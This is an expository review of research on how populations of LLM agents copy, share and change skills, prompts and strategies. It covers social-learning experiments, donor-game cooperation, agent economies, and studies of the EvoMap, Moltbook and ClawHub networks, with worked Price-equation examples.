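Pal and colleagues compared these societies with isolated searchers, keeping the best result from many separate attempts. The societies produced a wider and more resilient collection of technologies, but the isolated searchers remained competitive for the single strongest device. Downes (2026), in *SwarmWorld*, a commentary on the paper, quotes the paper's own qualification that interaction is most valuable "when performance depends on building and maintaining a technological ecology", and less so when the aim is one record-setting object. The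 calculation with parts would lead us to expect this, since a collection gives agents many things to combine and maintain, while a single record depends more on how widely they search.

Agents mostly began to reuse a technology after seeing a device in the shared space, and less often after hearing about it from another agent. They could also read and rerun an existing controller, so a working program could pass between agents intact. Adding explicit cultural mechanisms increased collaboration, but whether the devices worked better depended on which outcome the researchers measured and over what period.

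Some agents became explorers and others builders, caretakers or coordinators, although nobody assigned these roles. The roles are better evidence of coordination than of selection, because the agents began identical and their roles changed as the technology around them matured. An agent might repair things because there were now many things to repair. Cells in a body similarly specialise while carrying the same genes.

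The controllers are a stronger candidate for evolution because they vary and agents pass them on. Selection could also happen without anyone judging quality. Agents have more time to observe and reuse a device that stands longer, so they might copy the controllers of durable devices more often. To confirm this, researchers would need to trace which controllers descended from which and compare their reuse with what random copying would produce.

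### Copying from peers at equal cost

A group that shares discoveries may look better than a single agent merely because more agents have been searching. Jha, Kleiman-Weiner and Jaques (2026), in *From Solo to Social Learning*, compared groups that could copy with equally large groups that could not, after both had spent the same number of tokens. Their measure is:

ΔJ(C) = J_social(C) − J_solo(C)

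J is the average expected reward of the skills the agents are using, and C is the total number of tokens all agents have used so far, including those used in the search for skills that others later copy. A positive ΔJ means that the exchange helped beyond the benefit of having many agents search in parallel.

In the first experiment, ten agents chose repeatedly among 25 options. Each option had a fixed average payoff, which the agents had to estimate from noisy results. In each of 100 rounds, an agent could look at one peer's previous choice and its payoff before choosing an option. It had a total of 4,096 tokens for looking and choosing. If it ran out before choosing, it earned nothing that round.

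The peers' choices did contain useful information. A simple algorithm, with no language model, earned about 26 more units of reward over the 100 rounds when it could observe peers, mainly because it found good options sooner. The three language models did not get a clear benefit:

| Model | ΔJ at equal token cost (± standard error) | Change in total reward with peers | Change in reward per token with peers |
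|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | +0.14 ± 0.33 | +1.5% | −29.6% |
| Ministral-3-14B | +0.37 ± 0.34 | +4.0% | −41.8% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | −1.24 ± 0.45 | −20.7% | −51.9% |

After correction for multiple tests, none of the differences at equal cost is statistically significant, and the only significant fall in reward per token is GPT-OSS's.

In 93.2% of comparable cases, the option that GPT-OSS's agents copied was better than the best one they had found on their own, so poor choices of what to copy don't explain the result. But once the agents could see good options, they converged on them and tried far fewer others. Selection was working, but it reduced the variation it depended on. Qwen's agents also sometimes used so many tokens reasoning about peers that they had none left to make a choice. They completed a choice in 81.0% of rounds with peers, compared with 98.1% without.

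Jha and colleagues tried to fix both problems. In one test, they reserved half of each agent's tokens for the choice. In another, they blocked observation on a random 15% of occasions and made the agent try something new. Neither change made the social groups outperform the solo ones.

They connect the loss of exploration to a problem that Rogers described in 1988: copying benefits the copier, but if everyone copies, nobody discovers anything worth copying. A simple model shows how the benefit can disappear. Suppose a working skill is worth 10 units, and finding one privately costs 4, so a searcher gains 6. Copying a random agent costs only 1, but tasks change so fast that the copy works only if that agent found the skill itself. If a share s of agents search, then:

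copier's gain = 10s − 1

Copying yields more than searching as long as the share of searchers, s, is above 0.7. Agents therefore switch to copying until s falls to 0.7, where everyone gains 6, the same as if copying were impossible. Holding s at 0.85 would raise the average gain to about 6.2, but each copier would then gain 7.5 and each searcher only 6, so any searcher would do better by switching. The group could benefit from copying, but agents that each pursue their own reward would keep switching until that benefit was gone.

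This model leaves out improvement. If agents can revise what they copy, one agent's discovery can be the starting point for another's, as in cumulative culture. Jha and colleagues' second experiment allowed this by having agents write skill files for instruction-following tasks. In each round, agents could revise one of their own skills, copy a peer's or skip learning. Each agent earned reward only on its own tasks, and the models' weights stayed fixed.

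Agents copied skills, revised them and passed them on again. With access to peers, GLM-5.3-Flash's accuracy on separate test tasks averaged 1.3 percentage points higher over the course of learning, because its agents found useful skills sooner. GPT-OSS-120B used a third fewer tokens for learning. Neither model clearly outperformed independent learners that used the same number of tokens. Jha and colleagues therefore describe the learning as more efficient but not more effective. A group can raise its reward per token just by stopping its search early, without finding anything better.

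This experiment has variation and inheritance, and probably selection too, since agents could see what their peers had earned with a skill. By the end, most agents' skills descended from only one or two of the group's first revisions. Chance alone can cause such a loss of lineages, as in the neutral market runs. Whatever the cause, the loss means a mistake in one early skill could affect most of the group.

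*Group-Evolving Agents* (2026) reports a more favourable result from a system with sharing built in. It evolves a group of coding agents together and lets each use what the others learned during their own evolution. For the same number of evolved agents, this approach performed substantially better than evolving agents individually. According to the paper, sharing helps because it combines useful discoveries in the best agents instead of leaving them in separate branches that the search later abandons. The improvements were mostly to workflows and tool use, and they carried over to both GPT and Claude models. Better agents could also guide the repair of faulty ones.

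These results may not conflict with those of Jha and colleagues, because agents in the shared program do not have to decide whether exploring is worthwhile for them. The comparisons also differ, since methods that evolve the same number of agents can use different numbers of tokens. Reading and using other agents' experience takes computation. When *Economy of Minds* tested the group-evolution method as a competitor, it scored 50.0% on financial research tasks, against 45.0% for a single unevolved agent on the same model. On a set of difficult scientific questions, the group-evolution method averaged 1.8%.

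Sharing between branches also changes what evolution means here, because an agent can inherit a tool its own ancestors never had. Selection occurs if the program copies better agents more often, but the advantage over individual evolution comes largely from what agents pass to one another. The program also treats the group as the unit of evolution, which raises the separate question of selection between whole teams.

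### When success depends on the other agents

Cooperation is harder to select for than a useful tool, because an agent that helps others can lose its own place in the population. Vallinder and Hughes (2024) studied this in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* using the donor game, a standard exercise in research on reputation. Twelve agents each began with 10 units. In each of 12 rounds, the program paired them as donors and recipients, and each recipient got twice what its donor gave up. Agents never met the same partner again, so they couldn't repay a favour directly, but a donor could see how its recipient had treated others.

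After the last round, the six richest agents survived. Six new agents then read the survivors' strategies and wrote their own. This continued for ten generations, and every agent in a run used the same frozen model.

A simplified version of the game shows why generosity might not spread. Suppose every agent gives once and receives once. Agent i gives g_i, the average gift is ḡ, and for each unit that an agent gives above the average, others give it k units more. Its final balance is:

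10 − g_i + 2[ḡ + k(g_i − ḡ)]

The average balance is 10 + ḡ, so the group is richer when its members give more. But an agent's own balance changes by 2k − 1 for each extra unit it gives. If donors ignore reputation, k is 0, and each unit given leaves the giver one unit behind the others. The stingiest agents then survive, and the group gets poorer. An agent gains by giving more only if k is above 1/2, that is, if donors treat generous agents noticeably better than stingy ones.

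Vallinder and Hughes cite a similar condition from the theory of reputation, qb > c. Here b is the benefit to the recipient, c is the cost to the donor, and q is the probability that a donor knows the recipient's reputation. In their game b is twice c, so q would have to exceed 1/2. Even then, agents that give to everyone can undermine cooperation, because they reward stingy agents. Cooperation is more robust when an agent's reputation also depends on whom it refused to help, so that it can refuse a stingy partner without harming its own reputation.

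Cooperation rose over the generations with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, did not reliably rise with Gemini 1.5 Flash, and fell with GPT-4o. Claude's agents developed increasingly intricate ways to punish free-riders, including rules about how a partner's earlier partners had behaved. GPT-4o's agents became more distrustful and risk-averse. When the experimenters let agents give up some of their own resources to punish others, only Claude's groups used the option to score higher.

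All three models are now old, and repeated runs with the same model also gave different results. In a group of twelve, the first few strategies can have a lasting influence, so one run of ten generations is weak evidence of how a model's agents usually behave.

The donor game contains the elements of selection because strategies differ, the richest half of the agents survive, and newcomers base their strategies on the ones they read. However, newcomers also know the rules and are told to maximise their resources, so they can design a strategy as well as inherit one. Each newcomer reads all six surviving strategies, so it has no single parent.

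As Pilgrim and colleagues point out, Vallinder and Hughes acknowledge that they cannot rule out a mutation bias, meaning a consistent slant in how each model rewrites strategies. Each time Claude reads a set of strategies, it might write more cooperative ones, while GPT-4o might write more suspicious ones. This bias could explain why the two models showed opposite trends under identical rules, but so could selection, if Claude's agents rewarded generosity strongly enough for selection to favour it. A neutral condition like the one in the market experiment could separate the two explanations.

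*Economy of Minds* uses payments to handle the same dependence between agents. At each step of a task, the agents whose prompts match the current situation can bid to act. The highest bidder acts and pays its bid to the agent that acted before it. Any reward goes to the agent acting when it arrives.

Suppose a planner bids 2, an executor bids 3 and a verifier bids 4, and a correct answer earns 10. The planner pays 2 to the system and receives 3 from the executor, which in turn receives 4 from the verifier, so the planner and executor each gain 1. The verifier receives the 10 and gains 6. If the answer is wrong, the verifier loses 4 and the other two still gain 1 each. But repeated failures bankrupt the verifier. If no other agent is then willing to pay for the executor's work, the executor loses 3 each time, and the penalty moves one step back towards the source of the problem.

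Between tasks, the program charges every agent rent, so even an agent that rarely acts can go bankrupt. The program then replaces bankrupt agents and copies rich ones. At the first step where a new agent is eligible, it gets a fixed bid slightly above its highest rival's, which guarantees it one chance to act. For the final test, the program freezes the whole population.

This is selection on heritable differences, which are mainly in the prompts because every agent runs on the same frozen model. An agent's fitness depends on the other agents in the population. For example, an executor makes money only if another agent will pay to continue its work. On mathematics problems, the researchers partly built in the division of labour by starting the population with planners, executors and verifiers and giving each a short output limit.

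With Llama-3.1-8B, the initial population solved 15.9% of those problems. After training, the average across runs was 43.9%, and the best run reached 57.0%. The paper's headline comparison is between that best run and the 51.9% officially reported for the same model working alone without the restrictions, but the average run scored below the single agent. The economy turned weak, restricted agents into a much stronger group, but the evidence that the group beats one unrestricted agent is less convincing on this task.

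The results were stronger on two other tasks. On financial research, the trained population scored 60.0%, up from 45.0% at the start and above the 50.0% that agents reached by debating one another. In the other task, agents chose how to map 24 calculations from an image-recognition network onto a chip. The score combined energy use and delay, so lower was better. The population scored 39.3, compared with 43.1 for a single agent on the same model.

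Changing the rent or the size of the rewards lowered the average mathematics score to between 39.0% and 41.8%. The population still kept more than four fifths of its improvement over the starting agents, so the gain doesn't seem to depend on finely tuning these settings. Some of the gain may come from the model's corrections to bankrupt agents' prompts rather than from selection.

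## What open agent networks have selected for so far

In the experiments above, researchers chose which agents to copy or wrote the rules for choosing them. In a public network, many people run agents for their own reasons, and a platform sets rules for all of them. Researchers have collected large datasets from two such networks, EvoMap and Moltbook, and examined the safety of public skill registries such as ClawHub. In each case, we ask what varies, what agents copy, what makes a version successful and whether anything has improved.

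### How EvoMap ranks and rewards solutions

EvoMap is a network where agents share solutions to problems they have met. If the web shop's assistant belonged to EvoMap and kept getting a timeout error from a payment service, it would first search the firm's own store of solutions for a match, then the Hub, EvoMap's central registry. If neither had one, the assistant would work out a solution itself and could publish it for others.

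Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Behind EvoMap*, describe the three parts of a published solution, or asset:

- A Gene gives general guidance for a kind of problem. It states when the guidance applies, what the agent must not do and which tests a solution has to pass.
- A Capsule is a concrete solution, such as a code patch, with the error that should trigger its reuse and some data on how well it has worked.
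- An EvolutionEvent records the change that produced a Capsule and links the Capsule to the Genes that guided it.

In principle, this design meets the conditions for selection. Agents write different Capsules, other agents copy some more than others, and a modified Capsule keeps most of the original. The EvolutionEvents would also provide the ancestry records needed for a Price equation analysis.

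The Hub rejects assets that closely resemble existing ones and hides the rest until it promotes them. It promotes an asset when its Genetic Desirability Index (GDI) reaches 25 on a scale of 0 to 100. The official formula is:

GDI = 0.35 × intrinsic + 0.30 × usage + 0.20 × social + 0.15 × freshness

Usage measures how often other agents fetch the asset and reuse it successfully. The social part comes from other agents' votes, and freshness declines while the asset goes unused. The intrinsic part is the average of six numbers: the publisher's confidence in the solution, its run of successes, the size of the code change (smaller is better), the number of trigger conditions, the length of the summary and the publisher's reputation. The publisher reports the first five, and the Hub does not verify them.

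Agents pay credits to publish and fetch assets. A new agent starts with 200 credits and earns 20 whenever the Hub promotes one of its assets. Each time another agent calls the asset (selects and downloads it), the publisher earns 0 to 12 more, depending on the GDI. Agents can also compete for bounties, rewards that users offer for solving particular tasks.

### What agents reused

Ye and colleagues collected data from 11 February to 30 March 2026. The Hub then held 799,389 Genes and 792,481 Capsules, and the dataset covers 128,054 agents. The Hub had promoted 75% of the assets, but 98% of them had never been called by any agent.

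The few assets that agents did call were popular. Those in a group of assets on a similar topic averaged 648 calls, and the others averaged 247. The Hub also recorded a successful reuse for 97% of the Capsules that agents called. Such large differences in copying could produce strong selection if they depended on some heritable quality of the assets.

Calls may have depended more on timing. Within the topic groups, 92.8% of the called assets were older than 90% of the other assets in their group. If age made no difference, we would expect about 10%. Ye and colleagues point out that older assets have had longer to collect calls, so this isn't purely a preference for whatever came first. But calls tended to stay with the first asset used, and on average agents called only 0.31% of the assets in a group. A better solution that arrived later would have had trouble replacing the one already in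 use. If it was a small improvement on an existing Capsule, the Hub's check for similar assets might even have rejected it.

Low reuse may have had causes other than poor quality. About 59% of assets belonged to no topic group, and many of these may have solved problems that nobody else had. Some operators complained in an online forum that the Hub was often unavailable, and one claimed that it was down for 20 hours a day. An agent that can't reach the Hub has to write its own solution, even if a good one has already been published.

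### An abstract promoted as a solution

To find out what the Hub's score measured, Ye and colleagues registered new agents and had them publish the abstracts of academic papers instead of working solutions. They labelled these uploads as tests and attached a different set of claims to each group of 30.

| Claims attached to the abstract | Average GDI | Promoted Capsules with a lower score |
|---|---|---|
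| Typical: confidence 0.93, 323 successes in a row, 2 files and 30 lines changed, 3 triggers, 139-character summary | 38.6 | 65.0% |
| Least favourable: confidence 0.10, no successes, 8 files and 300 lines, 1 trigger, 50 characters | 23.9 | 1.6% |
| Most favourable: confidence 0.99, 10 successes, 1 file and 5 lines, 5 triggers, 200 characters | 40.2 | 75.3% |
| Most favourable, but with 8 files and 300 lines changed | 36.0 | 51.8% |

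For the abstract with typical claims, the Hub calculated an intrinsic score of 0.602, which contributed 0.602 × 35, or about 21.1 points, on the 100-point scale. The other three parts of the formula added 17.5 points, as they did in all four rows. A new asset therefore needs an intrinsic score of only (25 − 17.5)/35, or about 0.21, to reach the 25-point threshold.

No other agent could have used the abstract by then, because the Hub hides assets until it promotes them. Promotion earned 20 credits, as much as ten later calls at a GDI between 21 and 40, which earn 2 credits each.

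The Hub doesn't seem to calculate the intrinsic score exactly as documented, since the documented formula would give the typical claims about 0.78 instead of 0.602. Ye and colleagues also estimated the main formula's weights from real assets' scores and got 0.35, 0.29, 0.17 and 0.10, with a constant of −1.38. These weights are close to the official ones, but each part of the formula affects the ranking only if assets differ on it. About 99% of assets had a usage score below 0.1, 99% had no votes and 73% were less than 30 days old. Most of the differences in rank therefore came from what publishers had claimed about their own work.

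There is less evidence that many agents tuned these claims to raise their scores. Going from typical to ideal claims adds only 1.6 points, and only six promoted Capsules in the dataset had all the ideal values. The more basic failure is that an abstract that solved nothing scored higher than 65% of promoted Capsules, even though its claims were quite ordinary.

Assets that won bounties had a slightly higher median GDI than the rest (38.7 versus 35.5). Ye and colleagues take this as a sign that the score may partly reflect problem-solving ability. But EvoMap uses the GDI as one factor in choosing winners, so winners would tend to have higher scores even if the GDI measured nothing useful.

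The tests inside the Genes should have caught useless assets, but Ye and colleagues found that 66.0% of Genes contained no test and another 18.2% had only trivial ones, such as a command that prints "ok". To find less obvious trivial tests, they ran the tests in an empty environment without the Capsule, where a test that passes can't be checking the solution. The remaining 15.8% is an upper limit on the share of Genes with meaningful tests, because a test may need the Capsule to run and still check it badly.

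### Selection for publishing

EvoMap paid agents credits for publishing, whether or not anyone used the result, and agents could spend those credits on publishing more. An operator who automated the process could therefore fill the registry faster than one who published a single good solution. The most productive 10% of agents had 82.1% of all promoted assets, while only 19% of agents had ever published something that another agent called. One operator described using two AIs to collect credits, one that claimed tasks and generated solutions and another that reviewed and published them.

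The platform's rules favoured agents that published a lot and described their work in the right form. Whether this was selection in the full sense depends on how mass publishing spread. Operators may have copied each other's set-ups, which would count as inheritance, or each may have noticed independently that the platform rewarded publishing. Ye and colleagues did not trace this, so we don't know how much of the behaviour was inherited.

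The Capsules themselves lack the descent that evolution requires. The Hub held only 95 EvolutionEvents for almost 1.6 million assets. Agents may have modified many downloaded Capsules on their own machines, but without a public record of those changes, nobody can tell which solutions came from which. Little passed between agents through the network anyway, because they called so few of the assets. The study did not measure whether solutions became better at their tasks, and nothing in it suggests that they did.

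Ye and colleagues propose that the Hub check claimed code changes against the edit history recorded in Git and run the tests itself. They haven't tried either remedy on the live network. Running the tests would help only if the Hub also rejected tests that pass without the solution. Even with valid tests, small improvements would be hard to distinguish from luck.

Under either change, the Hub would still pay 20 credits for promotion. It could instead pay only for reuse, which is a better sign of usefulness, but someone with many agents could have them call one another's assets. The Hub would then probably have to check that a call came from an independent user and solved a real problem, which is much harder than counting downloads.

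### Moltbook and four causes of change

Moltbook, launched in late January 2026, is a discussion site like Reddit for AI agents only. Agents post in topical forums called submolts, comment on each other's posts and vote. They run on OpenClaw, an open-source program that keeps an agent working on its owner's computer. The owner gives the agent a personality in a text file and installs a Moltbook skill. Since early February, the skill has included an instruction to download a checklist from Moltbook every 30 minutes and carry it out.

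Agents in open networks vary in their personalities and posts. An agent can easily repeat a phrase it has just read, and an owner can easily reuse a prompt that got attention. Success could mean getting votes, getting replies or staying active, but the agents have no shared task, so it is hard to say what would count as improvement. Researchers have mostly studied why the agents' language changes or stays the same.

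Posts in a forum can become more alike for several reasons. The agents may have learned from each other, or agents that already wrote in the common style may have joined or stayed longer. Owners may also have told their agents what to post, or Moltbook may have changed the checklist that every agent follows.

### Stable averages without adaptation

In *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, Li, Li and Zhou (2026) tested whether agents learn from one another. They converted each post to a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so posts on similar subjects have similar vectors. After the first few days, the average vector for the whole site barely changed from day to day. Individual posts stayed very different from each other, and the agents' vocabulary kept changing as new phrases replaced old ones.

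An average can be stable even if agents don't influence each other, so stability alone doesn't show a shared culture. With tens of thousands of posts a day, individual differences largely cancel out, and the average stays about the same as long as the mix of agents does.

The more informative tests followed individual agents. In one, Li, Li and Zhou divided each agent's posts into consecutive groups of ten and compared the 30% with the most approval to the 30% with the least. If agents learned from votes, their next ten posts should have moved towards the popular ones and away from the unpopular ones. To see how much movement would appear by chance, the researchers shuffled the votes within each group and repeated the calculation. The results were almost the same.

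They also compared the 20 posts an agent wrote before commenting on another agent's post with the 20 it wrote afterwards. The agent's writing moved no closer to that post than to random posts from the same day. Agents were as likely to move away from the site's average as towards it.

These tests measure lasting changes in an agent's posts, which would require the agent to save what it had learned. The Moltbook studies differ on how much memory the agents have. If most of them save little, we should expect to see no learning, and the finding may not apply to agents that keep good notes. The tests would also not detect an agent that imitated the thread it was reading and returned to its usual style in the next one.

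### Attraction or adaptation

*Attraction, Not Adaptation* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports that individual forums developed more distinctive language. The study covered 42 active forums, called submolts, from late January to early May 2026. Posts became more alike in 23 of them, with a statistically significant trend in 12, and became significantly less alike in another eight. Over the same period, the site as a whole grew slightly more diverse, and a standard measure of the difference between two forums' vocabularies rose by about a third on average.

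If agents were adapting to their forums, those that stayed longest should have become more alike. Li, Han and colleagues tested this by repeating the analysis with only the agents active in at least 10 of the 18 weeks. None of the forums that had converged showed significant convergence among these long-term members. The earlier convergence seemed to come from which agents were present.

Newcomers already resembled the forum they joined. The similarity in meaning between an agent's first post and its chosen forum averaged 0.47, where 1 is the maximum, compared with 0.34 for a randomly chosen other forum. Agents whose posts were closer to the forum's average stayed active slightly longer (3.69 weeks against 3.40) and posted more often, and their posts received more votes.

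Agents joining and leaving can change a forum substantially, even if no agent changes its style or copies another's. Suppose 40 of a forum's 100 agents use legal jargon. If 50 agents join, 45 of whom use it, and 30 of the original members who don't use it leave, the share of agents using jargon rises from 40% to 71%.

The departures in this example change the mix of agents without reproduction, as deleting unused skills does. The arrivals are more like migration. The Price equation, in the form given earlier, requires every member of the new population to have a parent in the old one, and these newcomers have none. On Moltbook, differences in which agents arrived probably mattered more than differences in how long they stayed, since the latter were only about two days.

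Attraction and topic are hard to separate, because an agent's first post in a cybersecurity forum is likely to be about cybersecurity. To check this, Li, Han and colleagues compared forums with the agents' public descriptions of themselves. The descriptions explained only 5.6% of the variation in newcomers' similarity to their forum. When they sorted each forum's posts into five topics, some convergence remained within topics. However, they couldn't see the system prompts, which may be a much better guide than a short public description to what an agent will post and where.

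Their tests also don't rule out fast adaptation. An agent may read a forum's recent posts before it writes its first one, and a language model readily matches the style of the text in its context. Its first post would then resemble the forum, just as it would if the agent had joined a forum that already matched its style. Long-term members would show no gradual convergence because they had adapted from the start. To separate the two explanations, researchers could have the same agent write about the same subject with and without the forum's posts in its context.

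*Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) gives another reason to be careful about attraction. It reports that 97.9% of agents never posted in a forum that matched the topic of their profile, and that 92.5% of the 863 forums with enough posts to analyse covered nearly every topic. These findings are compatible with the growth of distinct vocabularies in the 42 busier forums, since forums can cover the same topics in different words. But they make it less plausible that agents deliberately chose suitable forums. Many may have gone where their owners or instructions sent them.

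### People behind the agents

Moltbook became famous when its agents appeared to found a religion called Crustafarianism, discuss their own consciousness and declare hostility to humanity. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) uses the timing of posts to argue that people were behind most of this. An agent that runs on a schedule should post at fairly regular intervals, whereas an owner can tell an agent to post at any moment.

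Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between posts by the average gap for each of 9,838 agents with at least five posts. If an agent posts every four hours on average and the gaps typically vary by one hour, the ratio is 0.25. Li classed the 15.3% of agents with a ratio below 0.5 as autonomous and the 54.8% with a ratio above 1 as influenced by people. The other 29.9% fell in between.

He then looked for the first post on each of six themes that had spread widely, and none came from an agent with clearly regular timing. The first posts on consciousness, Crustafarianism and cryptocurrency all came from agents with irregular timing. A fourth theme, in which agents talked about "my human", matched a suggestion in Moltbook's skill file.

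Irregular timing is weak evidence that a person is involved, though. Zerhoudi and colleagues examined the 100 most active agents still posting near the end of their study, and 99 had irregular timing. But these agents typically acted again within four minutes, and one performed 58,995 actions with a median gap of 0.012 seconds, which is too fast for a person to do by hand. Scripts that work in bursts and then stop also produce irregular gaps, so Li's method may count many automated agents as human-influenced.

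Li mainly checked the method using a 44-hour shutdown in early February, after which every agent needed new login credentials. Of the agents that posted in the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% had irregular timing, which he attributes to owners returning first and renewing their agents' access. The share of regular agents rose to 47.9% over the first few days, which he attributes to scheduled agents resuming without manual help. Both patterns could occur at different times, but his explanations contradict each other about whether scheduled agents needed their owners.

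There is better evidence for some large-scale manipulation. Four accounts posted about 32% of all comments in Li's data, almost all on one day. When several of these accounts commented on the same post, the median gap between their comments was 12 seconds. Li concludes that one person controlled all four, although their comments were more varied than he expected from a single operator.

Themes can evolve even when people do part of the copying. If owners saw Crustafarian posts getting attention and told their own agents to write similar ones, the theme would still vary, spread and pass from one post to the next. But human involvement undermines the claim that the agents started and sustained these themes by themselves.

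The most copied text on Moltbook was probably automated commands for creating cryptocurrency tokens, rather than anything from the religion. In the data of Zerhoudi and colleagues, which covered 40 days, one general forum contained 63.4% of all posts, and 64.1% of those were such commands, or about 41% of everything agents posted. Measured by number of copies, the commands were extremely successful, presumably because operators hoped to make money from repeating them. The count therefore reflects the operators' scripts and is very little evidence of what other agents preferred.

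### When the platform edits every agent

Moltbook can change many agents at once through its checklist. Zerhoudi and colleagues identified six changes to its instruction files from archived copies and compared the agents' behaviour before and after each one. When new limits on first-day activity took effect on 8 February, the average number of first-day actions per new agent fell from 32.9 to 4.0. After Moltbook banned cryptocurrency promotion in the general forum on 14 February, such posts fell from 24,055 to 4,167 a day.

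Enforced limits and explicit steps in the checklist worked much better than advice. Agents ignored general encouragement to upvote good posts until upvoting became a step in the checklist. This may also help explain why votes were only weakly related to what agents wrote. For example, the correlation between a post's length and its upvotes was only 0.06.

The before-and-after comparisons have no unaffected group, and the site was also changing in other ways. On 25 February, Moltbook introduced puzzles to verify that posters were AI agents and relaxed its advice on following others. Daily posts rose by 160% and the share flagged as spam nearly doubled, but we can't tell which change was responsible. The drop after the first-day limits is harder to dismiss because it was large and specific.

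These edits are an important source of error in studies of agent evolution. If a new checklist makes every agent post less, the population changes quickly and in one direction without any agent leaving more copies than another, so the whole change counts as transmission. Researchers unaware of the edit might attribute the trend to selection or to agents influencing each other.

### Moltbook in October 2026

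Moltbook is still running but has far fewer active agents than at its launch. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) counts 184,909 agents that had posted or commented by 6 October 2026. Weekly active agents peaked near 124,000 and have since fallen by more than a factor of ten. The site still gets about 10,000 new posts a day, but only a few tens of agents a day become active for the first time.

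Activity on Moltbook has also become more concentrated. *Quem decide o que a IA publica?* (2026), an analysis by the Brazilian magazine Exame, sampled 24,538 posts and found that ten accounts wrote 52% of the posts from June to September. During the site's viral phase, the top ten had written 6%. Meta bought Moltbook in March, between the two periods.

The topics have also changed. The share of sampled posts that mentioned consciousness or existence fell from 5.4% to 1.1%, while posts about building agents rose from 15.7% to 27.6%. A few busy accounts could explain this rise without the community as a whole becoming more practical. If 39% of the posts by the ten busiest accounts were about building agents, that would account for the rise even if everyone else wrote about it as often as before. Researchers would need to follow individual agents to find out whether any of them changed.

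### Skill registries

ClawHub is closer than Moltbook to a network where useful abilities could evolve, because the skills it shares can change what an agent can do. Ye and colleagues describe it as a passive store that doesn't check or maintain those skills, so obsolete and insecure versions can accumulate.

Of the 971,325 links that Zerhoudi and colleagues extracted from agents' posts and comments on Moltbook, 48.4% pointed to ClawHub's website. About 80% of all links were in comments, and the pattern resembled automated spam. How many agents see a skill may therefore depend on how heavily someone advertises it. The links don't show how many agents installed the skills.

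Research on such registries has concentrated on security. In their review, Ye and colleagues cite one study in which more than 90% of highly popular skills failed security checks, and another in which popularity on ClawHub did not guarantee safety. A skill that fails a check isn't necessarily malicious, and the checks are unreliable. In another study, which compared seven scanners, all seven agreed on only 0.12% of results.

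Even if the 90% figure were reliable, we would also need the failure rate among unpopular skills to show that copying favours unsafe ones. If 95% of unpopular skills failed, popular skills would be slightly safer. If only 60% failed, whatever makes a skill popular would also spread insecure code. That could happen without anyone preferring insecure skills, for example if skills that ask for broad access to a computer are also more convenient.

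Security scans also can't show whether skills are getting better, and neither can download counts alone. The web shop's database skill might have thousands of downloads because agents keep improving it and publishing their versions, or because everyone installs the same old file.

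## Whether the network itself can be selected, or only its parts

When a skill spreads from a registry to thousands of agents, the skill has left copies, but no network has. People who say that a network of agents "evolves" may mean any of three things:

- The mix of prompts and skills in the network changes.
- The pattern of roles and links changes, such as which agents review code and which can write to the shared folder.
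- Whole networks leave copies, and the copies inherit their organisation.

Suppose the web shop's ten assistants all adopt the instruction to back up the database. The mix of skills has changed, but every assistant still has the same job. If three of them then start reviewing the others' code, the organisation has changed too, much as it did when agents in SwarmWorld took on roles. But there is still only one team, and a team is a unit of selection only if there are several teams and some leave more copies than others because of how they are organised.

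### Selection between teams and inside them

Selection can act on teams and on the agents inside them at the same time, and in opposite directions. Suppose some of a firm's agents write up what they learn as skills for their teammates. Their team gets more done, but they finish fewer tasks of their own. Sharing tends to spread if the firm copies productive teams, but tends to decline if it also copies the most productive agents within each team.

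The Price equation can separate these effects. As *The Price Equation Program* explains, we can apply it to groups instead of individuals:

ΔP̄ = Cov(W, P)/W̄ + E(WΔP)/W̄

P is the proportion of a team's agents that share skills, W is the average number of copies its agents leave, and ΔP is the change in P within the team. The covariance measures selection between teams. The other term, which for single prompts measured changes made in copying, now measures all changes within teams. If copying is exact, these changes come from selection among each team's agents.

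Take two teams of equal size, and suppose that in each one, non-sharers leave 0.2 more copies than sharers:

| | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| Sharers at the start | 80% | 20% |
| Copies per agent, on average | 1.3 | 0.7 |
| Copies per sharer | 1.26 | 0.54 |
| Copies per non-sharer | 1.46 | 0.74 |
| Sharers among the copies | 77.5% | 15.4% |

The average number of copies over both teams is 1, so:

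between teams = (1.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2)/2 − 1 × 0.5 = 0.090

within teams = (1.3 × (−0.0246) + 0.7 × (−0.0457))/2 = −0.032

Sharers rise from 50% to 55.8% of all agents, even though their proportion falls in both teams.

The result would reverse if non-sharers left more than about 0.56 extra copies, or if the teams' copying rates were closer together than about 1.11 and 0.89. Moving agents between the teams could also reverse it. In the example, a team's copying rate is 0.5 plus its proportion of sharers. If the same rule held for teams with 70% and 30% sharers, selection between teams would add only 0.040 to the overall proportion of sharers, and selection within them would remove 0.042.

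Even without mixing, the rise in sharing is temporary. If the same rule and the same 0.2 difference apply in later rounds, sharing peaks at about 65% in the fourth round and then declines. By then about 94% of agents descend from Team A, so the teams hardly differ, while non-sharers keep gaining within them. Sharing can last only if new differences between teams keep arising, for instance because each new team is founded from only one or two agents.

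*Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) reports a similar conflict between language models in a game where players at a table contribute towards a common target and risk a loss if they miss it. When the population was a single table, selection favoured Qwen3-235B, the model that contributed least. It did better than its tablemates, but tables reached the target less often than when each model had an equal chance of a place. In larger populations, of at least seven or eight agents, selection favoured Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite at moderate and high risk. The winners could change when selection was weak or when one candidate model was removed.

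### When a team has an effect of its own

The covariance between teams can be positive even when an agent's team has no effect on how many copies it leaves. Suppose sharers leave 1.2 copies and non-sharers leave 0.8, whichever team they are in. A team with 80% sharers then averages 1.12 copies per agent, and a team with 20% averages 0.88. The covariance is 0.036, but only because the teams have different proportions of sharers.

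In *Beyond formal equivalence*, a review of 94 studies, Martins and Nomura (2026) stress that the algebra alone does not identify the level at which selection acts. They suggest contextual analysis is sometimes a better guide. For our teams, this would mean using a regression to predict an agent's number of copies from its own trait and its team's average. In the case just described, the team's average has no effect once we account for the agent's own trait. In the earlier example, sharing reduces an agent's number of copies by 0.2, while being in a team of all sharers rather than one with none increases it by 1.2.

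A team effect can be real even if teams don't reproduce. Martins and Nomura distinguish cases where groups are only the setting in which individuals do well or badly from cases where groups themselves survive, split or found new groups at different rates. The firm could produce the numbers in the table by copying single agents into a common pool, taking more from Team A. The mix of agents would change as calculated, but neither team would have produced a new team.

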